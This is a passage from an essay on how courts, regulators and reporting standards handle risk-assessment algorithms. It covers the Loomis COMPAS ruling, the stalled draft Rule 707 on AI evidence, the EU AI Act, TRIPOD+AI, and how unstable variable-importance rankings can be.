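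Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that classed him as high risk on all three scales, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation. Loomis received six years in prison and five years of supervision. He argued that using the scores violated due process because the formula was secret, the scores described groups instead of him, and they took sex into account.

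The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that secrecy did not stop Loomis from checking the 21 questions and answers listed in his COMPAS report or from arguing that the resulting scores were wrong. A defendant could use such a check to show that his file listed too many arrests, but not to find out how heavily each arrest counted.

The court did restrict how judges use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they may not treat them as the deciding factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe. They also have to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must list these limits in writing and should warn the judge that:

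- the developer has kept secret how it weighs the factors
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high risk
- the scores compare defendants with a national sample, nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring
- the developer did not design COMPAS for sentencing.

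The warning about minority offenders doesn't depend on any finding about the importance of race. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited ProPublica's comparison of error rates, among other research, but noted that Northpointe disputed it and said the court was in no position to judge the reliability of such studies. Proof that COMPAS made no use of race would not remove the reason for the warning, because age alone can produce a difference in classification between racial groups. The court expected officials to update the warnings as new data arrived, but set no standard of proof for changing one.

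Loomis's argument about sex raised the question of variable importance more directly. He maintained that COMPAS treated sex as a risk factor, while the state maintained that COMPAS scored men and women the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Neither side could prove its account because the formula was secret, and the court ruled without deciding which was right. It reasoned that including sex makes the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on his sex. A defendant who made the same argument about race would probably have trouble proving either that the score depended on race or that the judge relied on race.

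The sentencing judge also said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores. This is drop-one-variable reasoning, which can understate the scores' influence. When the criminal record and the scores support the same sentence, removing the scores may change nothing even if the judge gave them a lot of weight.

### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 already applies to an expert who relies on AI. The proposed Rule 707 would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the program and printed the result. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported in May that it would not advance the version released for public comment in August 2025. Its new draft would ordinarily require a party to have an expert explain how the system reliably produced the evidence.

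Rule 707 is therefore not in force, and the new draft would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes plans for a symposium in October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes, in an abstract reproduced in Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that the proposal did not survive public comment. That is true of the published wording, but in May the committee still planned to study the new draft.

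The draft's explanatory note lists factors for judges to consider, including whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have access to it, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. A party could probably satisfy the last factor by rerunning the program. A random forest with a saved seed gives the same importance ranking every time it is run on the same records, but data from a new group of defendants could still reverse that ranking.

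The note also says that judges should usually find a system unreliable if nobody can explain it, but that an expert can overcome this with validation studies that show a low error rate. This exception makes sense for a prediction, but not for a claim about importance.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act bans systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Other tools police use to assess the risk of offending or reoffending count as "high-risk", as do systems that help judges interpret facts and apply the law.

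Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. A developer could meet these requirements with a model that predicts equally well after each retraining but relies on different variables each time.

The Act's closest requirement to reporting variable importance is that developers describe "the relevance of the different parameters" in the technical documentation. They do not have to use a particular measure or report a margin of error. If a developer told a regulator that race was not relevant, the regulator would therefore have good reason to ask which measure that was based on.

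Article 86 gives people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An agency can explain how its current score affected one decision without knowing whether an equally accurate score would have used the same variables.

Under the 2024 text, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026, and public authorities had until 2 August 2030 to comply for high-risk systems already in use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk duties, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for law enforcement and judicial systems. The date for a particular tool therefore depends on the Act as amended and on when the tool came into use.

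### Reporting standards in science

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. It is a guideline, so it is mandatory only when a journal requires it. Authors should report how they chose the candidate variables, every step in building the model, the method of internal validation, and the model's performance with confidence intervals. They should also state whether they share their data and code.

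Many authors already have the results needed for a stability check, because internal validation usually means cross-validation or the bootstrap. If a team selects variables from 200 candidates and repeats the whole procedure on 500 bootstrap samples to correct its estimate of accuracy, it also gets 500 lists of selected variables. TRIPOD+AI covers the corrected accuracy, but no item requires the team to report how often each variable was selected, although this would take only one extra table.

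CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, includes robustness or sensitivity analysis, the methods used to explain a model, and how authors validated those methods. Authors can comply by honestly describing a weak validation. The statisticians Richard Riley and Gary Collins have recommended plotting how much each patient's predicted risk varies across models refitted to bootstrap samples. These plots would reveal many unstable models, but they can miss cases where two models make the same predictions from different variables.

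### A finding that meets the rules and reverses

Suppose an expert fits a random forest to a company's risk scores for 2,000 defendants. Race ranks third in permutation importance and employment fourth, and the gap between them is half its standard error. The expert uses held-out records, reports the model's accuracy with a confidence interval, and supplies the code and the seed. The expert concludes that "race is the third most important variable in this model of the score".

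If the error in the gap in importance between race and employment is roughly normal, employment will outrank race in about 31 percent of bootstrap samples. In new samples of 2,000 people, the figure would be about 36 percent if nothing else is known about the gap, because a new sample has its own sampling error. The finding that race outranks employment could still pass despite these reversals.

| Rule or standard | Force in December 2026 | How the near-tie could go unnoticed |
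|---|---|---|
| Rule 702 | Binding in federal trials | Nobody objects, or the judge leaves it to the jury |
| *Loomis* | Binding at sentencing in Wisconsin | The warnings do not mention importance rankings |
| Draft Rule 707 | Not in force | Rerunning the code gives the same ranking |
| AI Act documentation | Binding, with staggered dates | The developer can list relevant variables without margins of error |
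| TRIPOD+AI | Recommended, unless a journal requires it | The confidence interval is for accuracy |

The expert could avoid the problem by reporting that race and employment are too close in importance to rank. Under Rule 702, an opposing lawyer has a good argument for limiting the expert's testimony to that statement, but the lawyer must first see how large the gap between the two estimates is.

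### Open formulas, secret formulas and validation

In a 2019 article, Cynthia Rudin argued that nobody should use a black-box model for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs as well. Her main example was a short list of rules that predicted rearrest in Broward County about as accurately as COMPAS. The list predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It therefore predicts rearrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for a woman of the same age with no record. Anyone reading the rules can see that they use sex and not race, whereas Loomis could not establish anything as basic about his own score.

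Publishing the rules shows exactly how this list treats each person, which is what a defendant needs to know. A researcher who wants to know what causes reoffending would learn much less from it. Publication does not make the rules stable, though, and another sample might well have produced rules that used different ages or left out sex.

Developers have a commercial reason for secrecy, since a competitor could copy a published formula. They can also point out that agencies can test predictions without publishing anything. Equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* stresses the Wisconsin Supreme Court's conclusion that judges may consider the scores if they use them properly. The validation studies cited in the court's opinion had mixed results. A New York study found satisfactory accuracy. In California, a 2007 review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners,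 while a 2010 study found that the general risk scale met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not.

Others put validation ahead of explanation even when nothing about the model is secret. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current methods cannot reliably explain a model's decision about an individual patient, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard. The 70-gene breast cancer test supports their argument, because it was useful in a trial even though its list of genes was not reproducible.

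The argument is weaker in sentencing, where the reason for a prediction matters as well as its accuracy. Loomis cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down different minimum ages for men and women buying weak beer, although the state had statistics to justify the difference. The Wisconsin court did not have to apply that reasoning because Loomis had made no equal protection claim. But a score that used race to gain accuracy could do very well in a validation study, so such a study can't replace examining the formula. If a state wants to keep the formula secret, the research licences mentioned in the draft note to Rule 707 would at least let independent evaluators examine it.
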